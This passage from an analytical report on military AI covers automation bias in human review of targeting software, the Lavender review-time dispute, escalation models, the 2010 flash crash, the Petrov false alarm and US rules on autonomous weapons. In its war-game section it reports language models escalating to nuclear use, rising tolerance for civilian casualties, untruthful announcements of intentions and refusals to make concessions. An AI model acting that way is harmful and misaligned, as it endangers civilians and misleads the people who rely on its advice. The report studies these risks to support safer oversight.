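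The high rates of rejection are weak evidence that officers will ignore good software. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice, and they describe the rounds they counted as those in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Yet the totals behind the percentages, 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets, are about as large as the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which the participant had already given the AI's answer. If so, someone who identified every aircraft correctly and never switched would count as rejecting correct advice in 50 per cent of rounds, because half of the advice was correct. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

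### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that training explains the difference, since West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and about decisions with grave consequences. The cadets knew more about AI and were more sceptical of it. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, whereas the public leaned the other way. They also gave more weight to an adviser described as "extensively tested", while the public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. That habit would be sound with a real system, but it didn't help in the experiment because the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong just as often.

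Other explanations also fit. The public had scored barely above chance in practice, and people who are guessing have little reason to defend their first answer. The cadets were volunteers, 45 per cent of those invited, and they took the test three years later than the public, when AI was far more familiar. In the statistical model, neither knowledge of AI nor practice results predicted who followed wrong advice, so the gap may come from motivation or something else about people who choose an army career. Only an experiment that trains some cadets and not others could show whether training explains the gap.

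The result may not carry over to a fused picture in combat. The participants could compare each aircraft with a drawing of the features, so they could see the evidence they needed to catch the AI's mistake. Kahn and colleagues left the harder pictures, in which one feature was completely hidden, out of the error rates because that evidence was missing. An officer who sees a symbol marked "rocket launcher" is like a participant looking at one of those harder pictures, or worse off if she can't open the video.

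The task also made people commit to an answer before they got the advice, whereas Maven's analysts see the yellow box from the start. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and no lives depended on the answers. The advice was wrong half the time, so participants would soon have learned to be careful with it.

Reliable software may make reviewers less careful. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people monitor an automated system while doing other tasks. They caught 82 per cent of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33 per cent when its reliability stayed constant. After a targeting system has been right for a week, its reviewers may therefore be less likely to notice an error.

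Neither study tested whether people notice when software misses something. If it fails to flag a school bus in the target area, for example, the reviewer has no wrong recommendation to reject and has to notice the omission herself.

### Officers, doctors and wrong advice

There is little public evidence on how serving officers behave with such tools. Paul Lushenko's *AI, Trust, and the War Room* (2025) reports a survey experiment in the US military that varied the features of hypothetical systems to find out which ones affect trust. Kahn and colleagues summarise this line of research as showing that soldiers trust AI in principle but hold conservative views on its proper use and oversight. Survey answers about hypothetical systems are a poor guide to what people do when they are tired and have many targets waiting.

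Doctors provide better behavioural evidence, because experimenters can give them realistic cases with known answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial, suggests that training does not fully protect people from wrong AI advice. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Half received a language model's correct advice on six cases, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of them. All were free to ignore the model and could consult other sources. The first group scored 85 per cent and the second 73 per cent.

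Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors more than a short course does, but even experienced reviewers make many more mistakes when the AI is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast scans with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced group rated 82 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45 per cent when it was wrong. The least experienced group fell from 80 per cent to 20 per cent.

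In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 specialists to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images. The AI improved their results on average, but in 7 per cent of cases its bad advice made them abandon a good first estimate. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to pull their estimates further towards the AI's wrong answer. So extra time may do little for a reviewer unless they can use it to open the video or request another picture.

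Human review can also make good recommendations worse. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. When the AI alone was better than the people alone, the two together tended to do worse than the AI.

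Review can still be worthwhile, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrongly. A reviewer stops 30 of the wrong ones but also rejects 95 valid ones. She has raised the number of errors from 50 to 115, but she has also cut the number of wrong strikes from 50 to 20, and her staff can look again at the 95 valid targets tomorrow. Delaying valid strikes to prevent wrong ones is worthwhile for most targets on land, but it may be disastrous when the target is a missile about to hit a ship.

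### The 20 seconds

A widely quoted figure on human review in war comes from Abraham's 2024 investigation of Lavender, the Israeli system that scored people in Gaza as suspected militants. An intelligence officer told him of spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. This could catch cases where a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not the other errors that Abraham's sources described, such as mistaking a policeman for a militant.

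Two critics of military AI have built on this account without adding evidence to the original interviews. Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign policy magazine, cites it to claim that approval shrank to a few seconds of rubber-stamping. The Lemkin Institute, which campaigns against genocide, argues that a twenty-second assessment is not meaningful control over targeting, because control includes considering how circumstances might change.

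Kahn and colleagues say in a footnote that the early reports of operators having only seconds were probably incorrect. Citing a *Washington Post* investigation by Elizabeth Dwoskin, they write that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders would accept under their rules of engagement. On this view, the errors came from a policy that a more attentive operator would also have applied.

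The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. If commanders accept any score above some threshold, an officer who checks only the target's sex is doing the only check the policy leaves to her. The figure may also describe just one stage. Deciding that a name belongs on the list can take seconds even if locating the person and planning the strike take hours, and the later stages won't correct a mistaken name unless somebody re-examines it. The military requires analysts to examine each target independently, but that doesn't show how long they spent.

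The workload makes short checks plausible. At 20 seconds each, one pass through the 37,000 names that Lavender reportedly marked would take about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take almost 6,200 hours, or 770 eight-hour shifts. The army could have staffed that over several months. Records of when officers opened and approved each file would show how long the checks took, but the army has not released any. Until it does, the 20-second figure is best treated as credible testimony about how some officers worked, not as a measured average.

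### Testimony in Congress, and the reply

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives that holds hearings but cannot pass bills, took up the question of human control over military AI on 16 September 2026. Its hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses, including experts from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. Before a vote on the annual defence bill, a group of former officials and AI policy advocates had made a related point to Congress in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation. They wrote that the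 person approving a decision needs enough time and information to do more than rubber-stamp it.

Supporters of the software reply that officers who no longer copy coordinates between programs or search through hours of video have more time to consider whether a strike is wise. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, made a similar case to a House subcommittee in May, presenting the tools as a way to amplify human judgement (Stanley (2026), in *Science and Technology Posture Hearing*). *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, also reports the argument that AI can improve commanders' awareness and lighten their mental load, but it urges governments to study how the systems shape what commanders see.

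David Deptula, a retired general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. But the same software can do either, depending on how much work a commander gives the reviewers.

If 20 people work eight hours each, and every target takes one person 55 minutes to prepare and five to review, they finish 160 targets. Suppose software then cuts the preparation to five minutes. The supporters are right if the commander still wants 160 targets, because the staff can then spend 55 minutes reviewing each one, which is enough for every check in the earlier table except a long watch for civilians. If he wants as many targets as possible, the witnesses are right, because the staff can produce 960 with the same five-minute review.

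The war with Iran began much more like the second, judging by the number of first-day strikes and reports that commanders bypassed alerts about old intelligence. A commander who wants the time saved to go into judgement has to limit how many targets each reviewer handles, as airlines limit pilots' hours.

### Designing a better review

Asking reviewers for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice is among the best-supported measures that researchers have tested. In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-loop Process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues found that wrong advice reduced people's accuracy most when they saw it before making their own judgement. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this measure, as well as delaying the advice and hiding it until the user asked for it. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more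 than simple explanations did, but participants liked the most effective ones least. An army that chooses its software by user preference may therefore choose the version that protects users least against wrong advice.

Before Maven labels the objects in thousands of drone videos, an analyst could label the few hundred targets near homes, schools or hospitals, where a mistake would do the most harm. There are too many objects for her to label them all.

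Explanations from the software are less reliable than they sound. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. A language model can write a persuasive paragraph for a bad target as easily as for a good one. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the best designs make people assess the output critically and verify it independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A link to the original video, or a note such as "last picture: 2015", is more useful than a summary of the video.

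A second reviewer adds little if she relies on the same label as the first. *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, found that two-person crews in a flight simulation made about as many automation bias errors as people working alone. The second reviewer should therefore start from different material, such as public maps and recent pictures without Maven's label. Accountability can also reduce errors. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, participants made fewer errors when told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An army that counts only approved targets holds its reviewers accountable for how many targets they approve, not for whether their decisions are accurate.

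Rare mistakes need a different remedy, because people often miss things they seldom find. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), in which people looked for tools among other objects. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Airports respond by projecting fake weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags. A targeting staff could plant false targets in the same way, with a technical block to keep them from ever reaching a weapon. If 100 of 5,000 targets were plants, the ten reviewers would spend about five hours a day on them in total, and the commander would learn every day what share they had caught.

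Gaube and colleagues also distinguish between watching single outputs as they appear and monitoring the whole system's performance over time. To monitor the system, a separate team of four or five people could take 100 approved targets at random each day and spend 20 minutes on each. They would usually be too late to stop a bad strike, but if eight of the 100 relied on pictures more than ten years old, they could warn everyone else about that kind of record before the next day's list.

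Such audits need a record of what the software recommended, what the reviewer opened and how long she looked. When asked about civilian deaths in reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine even whether AI had played a part, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*.

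## When two fast systems face each other

A reviewer can check every target carefully and still take part in an escalation that neither side wants, because the threat on her screen may be the enemy's reaction to her own forces. Suppose software on one side of a border detects the other country's drones moving closer and switches on more radars to track them. The other country's software classifies the new radar signals as preparation to shoot the drones down, and recommends moving rocket launchers within range of the radars. The first country's satellites then detect the launchers moving. Every report is true and both systems work as designed, but each classifies the other's response as a new threat.

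### A simple model of escalation

Suppose each side answers the other's last move with one that is c times as large. After n exchanges, the level of the conflict is:

level = starting level × cⁿ

If c is 1.2, ten exchanges multiply the level by about six. If c is 0.8, they reduce it to about a tenth. (The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson described arms races with related equations in the 1930s.)

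c can exceed 1 even if neither government is aggressive. If both intend to match each other's moves, but both systems overestimate every move by 20 per cent as a precaution, c is 1.2.

When the two sides behave differently, whether the crisis grows or dies down depends on the product of their factors. If one answers with 1.5 times what it received and the other with 0.6 times, each pair of moves multiplies the level by 0.9, and the crisis slowly dies down. A restrained government can therefore calm a crisis alone, but only if it is willing to give back less than it gets every time.

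False alarms can keep a crisis going even when c is below 1. If false alarms add one unit to every move, the level settles at 1 / (1 − c), which is 5 units when c is 0.8 and 20 when c is 0.95. Two countries can seem stable for years at the higher level, even though a slight rise in c would start escalation.

The formula leaves out time, which determines whether anyone can step in. Ten exchanges at one a day take ten days, which gives diplomats time to meet, but at one every ten seconds they take 100 seconds. At that speed, an officer who needs five minutes to understand what is happening would be 30 exchanges behind, and by then a c of 1.2 would have multiplied the level by more than 200. Real forces would run out of weapons first, and real governments don't multiply each response by a fixed factor.

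### The flash crash of 2010

Stock markets offer a well-documented case of programs reacting to each other. On 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down more than 4 per cent fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises the joint report of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

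At 2.32 p.m. a fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It sold them all in 20 minutes, though the company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. These firms avoid holding large amounts, so at 2.41 they began to sell, and in about four minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts. The rise in volume made the fund's program sell faster. The price fell 3 per cent in those four minutes. Then, in 14 seconds, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Much of the volume was the same contracts changing hands, which made the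 market look busier than it was, just as copies of one camera report can look like several sightings. The price dropped another 1.7 per cent.

At 2.45 and 28 seconds, the exchange's software stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The CFTC explained in testimony that this circuit breaker triggers when a chain of "stop" orders, which take effect once the price reaches a set level, could move the price too far. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise, although the fund's program kept selling until about 2.51. The pause worked because it gave buyers time to return. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with leading to the recovery. It has an interest in that conclusion, but the regulators also judged that such a pause can restore order.

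Other pauses did harm. Many trading firms' systems stopped automatically when prices moved too far, and so many firms withdrew at once that some shares had almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from their level a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

People still dispute what started the crash. Fortune (2016) reports that many people, as well as the exchange, criticised the regulators' emphasis on the fund's sale. In 2016 the trader Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and to spoofing, which here means placing orders he intended to cancel. CFTC's *Release Number 7486-16* states that the conduct of Sarao and his company contributed to an extreme imbalance between orders in the E-Mini market. On either account, other programs' reactions made the fall much worse.

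The comparison with war fails because of how the crash ended. One exchange could stop every E-Mini trader at once, but no operator can do that to two states. Exchanges can also cancel trades after the fact, which is impossible with a missile strike. A five-second pause did traders little harm, whereas a pause in a war may help whichever side is preparing the next attack. Most military moves are also far slower than trades, since a fleet takes days to cross an ocean, so the closest parallels are in computer networks and air defence, where software can respond in seconds.

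### War games with language models

Researchers have also had language models play governments in simulated crises. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five models in three scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack. In each simulation, one model played all eight imaginary nations, which chose from 27 actions each day for 14 days. All five models escalated at first, often suddenly, and the nations built up their forces even though they could have disarmed.

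In the neutral situation, 0.21 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear, which averaged 1.2 per game because each game involved hundreds of actions. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, but a version of GPT-4 without safety training chose them for about 7 per cent of its actions. These models are long out of date, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found similar results in 12 newer models in 2025. It adds that no method can yet verify whether an advanced model would escalate catastrophically.

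Elbaum and Panter replied in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) that users can control much of this behaviour. They repeated the neutral game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and scored each action from −2 for peace moves to 60 for nuclear attacks. Lowering the "temperature", which sets how random the model's word choices are, cut the average score by 48 per cent. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut it by 57 per cent. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

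The experiment shows that instructions matter, but ten games per setting with one small model are not enough to support Elbaum and Panter's full conclusion. Under the best instructions, conflict still grew over the 14 days, but more slowly. They also did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their aims. A government that thought it was losing might remove such instructions from its own system, and it cannot control which instructions the other side uses.

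Tolerance for civilian deaths can rise during a crisis too. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. The average value for expected civilian casualties in the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the most detailed recent study. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention, truthfully or not, and secretly chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use against forces in the field, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession available, even when it was losing.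 After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

Two of the three all-out wars were accidents. Under the simulation's accident rule, a chosen action was occasionally replaced with a more violent one, and only the side that had made the move was told. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. The accident rule turned both into full-scale war, since one small error is enough when two sides are already close to the top of the escalation scale.

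The pairing of players mattered as much as any single player, as expected from the simple model, which multiplies the two factors. In a crisis over an alliance, Claude and Gemini reached the threat of all-out nuclear attack in a game of 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same crisis for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals such as alerts. Each pairing played only one game, so the comparison is more an illustration than a measurement.

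GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. Two other studies from 2026 tested the same model and got very different results.

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 chose to use nuclear weapons |
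|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation in a crisis, from five options | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, open-ended | Long crisis against another model | 17% of games |
| Payne, with deadline | The same, with a fixed end | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Last move of a board game against a defenceless opponent | 93–100% of runs |

The rows show different measures, but most of the gap must come from the set-up, since the model is the same. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) told the models that their leaders expected to win, ruled out retaliation and did not mention civilians. A launch under those conditions may only reflect the scenario the model was given. No single figure from these studies is a model's general escalation rate.

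The language of the prompt can change whether a model launches. In a version of Touchent's game in which neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. In another version, in which its side was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of English runs. That rate rose to 93 per cent when it was also told to do all its reasoning in English, and was 37 per cent when it was told to do so in Japanese. But five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language.

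*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to how a headquarters might use such a model. Most nuclear-armed states have pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear use, so a model would more likely influence the decision through its advice. Jensen and colleagues asked eight models to advise various countries in 76 escalation scenarios. Depending on the model, 8 to 23 per cent of answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use, almost always a threat. The average was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real doctrines. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and about 4 for GPT-5.2.

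Jensen and colleagues also asked each model every question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent the answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A commander who asks once may therefore be advised to make a nuclear threat that the model would not have recommended on a second try.

None of this predicts what a military system would do with other instructions, real intelligence data and a person approving each step. Jensen and colleagues also collected no human answers, so there is little to compare the results with. They cite a US–China war game by Lamparth and colleagues in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. The studies do give good reason not to assume that a model will avoid escalation in a crisis just because it did so in one test.

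### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The display showed the alarm's reliability as the highest possible. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors within minutes whether it was real. He reported a false alarm, and no missiles arrived. The satellites had apparently detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

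In a 1999 interview with the *Washington Post*, Petrov said that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radars showed nothing. His first argument amounts to a likelihood ratio, like those used to judge a flagged vehicle. Suppose Petrov had thought a real attack and a fault equally likely before he considered the number of missiles. If one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, but half of all faults would show so few, the probability of an attack falls from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent. The satellite system reported launches without comparing their number with the size of a plausible attack.

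Engineers could add that comparison to a modern system, but it would not catch every false alarm. In November 1979, a training scenario got into the live computers of the North American air defence command and showed a massive Soviet attack. Petrov's argument about numbers would have made that alarm more convincing. American officers instead checked the data directly from the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles.

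Petrov may have prevented a nuclear war, as is often claimed, but he had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have doubted the alarm too. Much of the story also rests on his own account. He told the BBC in 2013 that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he thought the others, as professional soldiers, might have reported the alarm as real. If he was right, the safeguard depended on who was on duty. An army that relies on a person's doubt has to train its officers to question alarms, give them evidence from a different kind of sensor, and leave them enough time to examine it.

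### How better information and defence can steady a crisis

Speed can also make a crisis safer. If leaders have 15 minutes of warning and their staff need ten to assess an alarm, five remain for the decision. Software that assesses the alarm in two minutes leaves 13. Better sensors reduce false alarms, and a clearer picture gives each side less reason to add a margin for the worst case, which lowers c. In the border example, software that correctly identified the drones as unarmed might not have recommended switching on more radars.

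A good defence makes it easier to respond with restraint. In April 2024 Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel. Israel and its partners shot down nearly all of them, and Israel answered with a small strike near Isfahan, in Iran. Israel's government would have faced much more pressure to hit back hard if a hundred missiles had landed in cities. The two countries were at war in June 2025, but interception had given both governments a way to end the 2024 exchange.

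The strongest doubts are about defences that also make a first strike more attractive. Suppose a country has a shield that stops 90 per cent of missiles, and its rival has 100 missiles. If the rival fires them all, ten get through. If the shielded country strikes first and destroys 80 on the ground, only two of the remaining 20 get through. The shield works best if its owner strikes first, so the rival has reason to build more missiles or to fire at the first alarm. Tracking also serves both defence and attack. A picture showing the rival's launchers in their garages is reassuring, but it also provides coordinates that can be used to attack them.

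Understanding an opponent does not guarantee restraint either. In Payne's open-ended games, Claude's forecasts of the other side's next move missed by an average of only 85 points on a scale that rises to 1,000. Yet across the whole tournament, Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games. Better information steadies a crisis between governments that want to avoid war, but a government looking for an opening can use it to attack.

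### Brakes on escalation

Armed forces can slow retaliation without slowing defence. An interceptor has to launch within seconds, but a strike on the base that fired the missile can usually wait an hour, unless that base is about to fire again. A delay by one side slows the exchange, but only if the other side waits for a reply before it strikes again. If one country takes an hour over each reply and the other takes ten seconds, ten alternating replies take about five hours, compared with 100 seconds if both take ten seconds. The slower side may lose weapons while it waits.

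A limit on the size of automatic responses can also restrain escalation. With a c of 1.2, the level passes twice its starting point at the fourth exchange. If the software needs approval to go beyond that point, the decision reaches a person after four exchanges instead of 30. At ten seconds each, four exchanges take only 40 seconds, so the software has to stop and wait for approval, because an alert to a supervisor would come too late. Retaliation in computer networks needs the tightest limit, because the software may not be able to identify the attacker.

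The flash crash suggests that such a stop should block new attacks while keeping the defences and the fused picture working. In the crash, the trading firms' own pauses made matters worse because they removed buyers as well as sellers. A military system that shut down entirely when events moved too fast would likewise switch off its interceptors and sensors, leaving its side blind and more afraid.

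Hotlines let governments explain what sensors can't show, such as that a launch was an accident. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, after important messages took hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) tested a simple version of a hotline with four language models. In each round, two players chose whether to attack or do nothing. Striking first had the highest payoff, but mutual peace had a higher payoff than mutual attack.

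| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| The same, with public messages | 42.5% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who know the last round | 100% |

Messages reduced war by about a third, apparently because the models were less inclined to strike first when they knew they would be able to talk. Persuasion probably wasn't the cause, since almost all the wars in the version with messages began in the first round, before either player could read anything from the other. The last row of the table fits Payne's finding about deadlines, since a known end removes the reason to preserve trust. Chupilkin warns against applying the results directly to states.

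A real hotline also works only if somebody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and Beijing declined. Advance notice depends less on goodwill during a crisis. In 1988, Washington and Moscow agreed to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles at least 24 hours ahead. Software can check an alarm against such notices immediately, whereas a telephone call takes minutes, during which fast systems may have responded to each other dozens of times.

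Where language models advise a staff, some checks on escalation take very little effort. The staff can ask the model the same question five times, changing the order of the options and leaving out words such as "existential", and show the commander how much the answers differ. They can also require every list of options to include at least one concession, with an argument for it. Payne's models could choose from eight concessions and never chose one, so a commander who sees only a model's preferred options may never see a concession.

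## What the rules require

No law requires a staff to show its commander a concession, or to ask a language model the same question five times. Governments wrote most of the rules on military force for weapons and the people who fire them. Fusion software is used earlier, to combine the reports, label the lorry and recommend a battery. A rule may cover those steps or only the firing of the weapon.

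### The law of war

The law of war applies to every attack in an armed conflict, whatever software the attacker uses. The main rules on targeting are in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977). Britain has joined the protocol, but the United States has not. The United States accepts the basic rules as custom that binds everyone, though it disputes some details.

Under the rule of distinction, forces may attack only fighters and military objectives, such as a lorry full of rockets. If it is doubtful whether a school or a house is in military use, the protocol requires the attacker to presume that it isn't. The US military's law of war manual has contained a similar presumption since 2023. Neither text sets a percentage for how certain the attacker must be. A detector whose flags are right 19 per cent of the time, like the one in the launcher example, can't resolve the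 doubt by itself, but lawyers don't agree on whether one that is right 80 or 90 per cent of the time could.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, and a commander may base both on the fused picture. If the display shows no civilians near a launcher, he needs to know whether a drone has actually surveyed the area. The law also doesn't set how many civilian lives may be risked to destroy a launcher, so if an assignment program uses a fixed ratio, somebody chose it.

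Attackers must also take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not. Of these rules, this one bears most directly on fusion. A captain with eight seconds to stop a missile can verify very little, but a staff preparing targets for the first day of a campaign sets much of its own pace. That staff can hardly call a check unfeasible if it ran out of time only because it chose so many targets. Better software can also raise the standard. Once Maven can compare a target with public maps in seconds, commanders will find it hard to excuse skipping the comparison, or bypassing an alert about old intelligence, as they reportedly did before the strike on Minab.

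The duty to cancel an attack continues after approval. In the earlier example, the best plan switched a missile from the lorry to the launcher when the attacker lost its drone. Different people are near the launcher, so somebody has to assess it as a target before the missile turns.

The law covers fusion and recommendation indirectly, through the people who rely on them. It makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain they may use AI, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ, an Oregon television station. A commander can't defend an unlawful strike by saying that a computer recommended it. But holding commanders responsible after a strike gives software designers little guidance on how long a reviewer should have, or what she must be able to open on her screen.

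Before any attack takes place, the protocol requires a state that develops or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether the law would forbid its use. A drone that picks its own targets plainly needs such a review. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets needs one, because it is not a weapon but may well be part of a method of warfare. A single review also suits a missile better than a program that its developers update every few weeks.

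The United States reviews new weapons under its own policy. In the counter-drone memo of November 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. The legal reviews remain, but they now pass through the counter-drone task force, whose job is to get the equipment into use. Vincent reports that the corrected memo sends completed reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser, and drops a line about coordinating a separate review before fielding.

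### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Its central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This wording does not require a human in the loop. A Pentagon official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", but the directive's text does not contain that phrase. Michael Horowitz, who co-authored the experiment with 9,000 people and was the official in charge of updating the directive in 2022, treats the supposed requirement as a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). Someone who sets the area, time limit and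 target type in advance may have exercised an appropriate level of judgment without approving any individual shot.

The directive never defines "appropriate". American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon and its surroundings, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. That is reasonable, since a ship's gun and an attack on a city need different rules. But the vagueness also means an outsider can seldom show that a particular system breaks the standard.

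The definitions matter more in practice, because they determine which weapons need approval from senior officials. The first section gave the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons and some defensive and non-lethal ones. The categories apply to examples from earlier sections as follows.

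| System | Category | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks targets for an officer | Not a weapon system | Directive doesn't apply |
| Missile aimed at a launcher that an officer selected | Semi-autonomous | Not needed |
| Supervised ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles | Autonomous, but exempt as local defence | Not needed |
| Drone that searches an area and attacks any launcher it finds | Autonomous | Needed twice |
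| Agent that strikes back at an intruder's server | Cyber capability | Directive doesn't apply |

The first two rows together cover most of what happened to the lorry and the launcher. If Maven finds the target, labels it and proposes the battery, and an officer accepts after ten seconds, the missile still counts as semi-autonomous. The directive allows software to cue targets and set priorities as long as the operator keeps control of the decision to select them. It sets no minimum time or evidence for that decision. It requires data sources that the relevant personnel can understand and audit, but only for weapon systems.

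A lawyer could also argue that Maven is part of a weapon system. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as a weapon together with the related equipment it needs to work by itself, and software that sends fire orders to artillery might count as related equipment. Even then, the combination would be semi-autonomous as long as an officer selected each target, so it would not need senior approval. Without the officer, it would be an autonomous weapon system, regardless of which computer selected the targets.

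Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole attack by themselves, but operators run them with a person approving each strike, according to Just Security. Under the directive, a weapon is exempt from the senior review as semi-autonomous only if it has no mode in which its makers intend it to work autonomously, so an army can't avoid the review just by promising to leave such a mode off.

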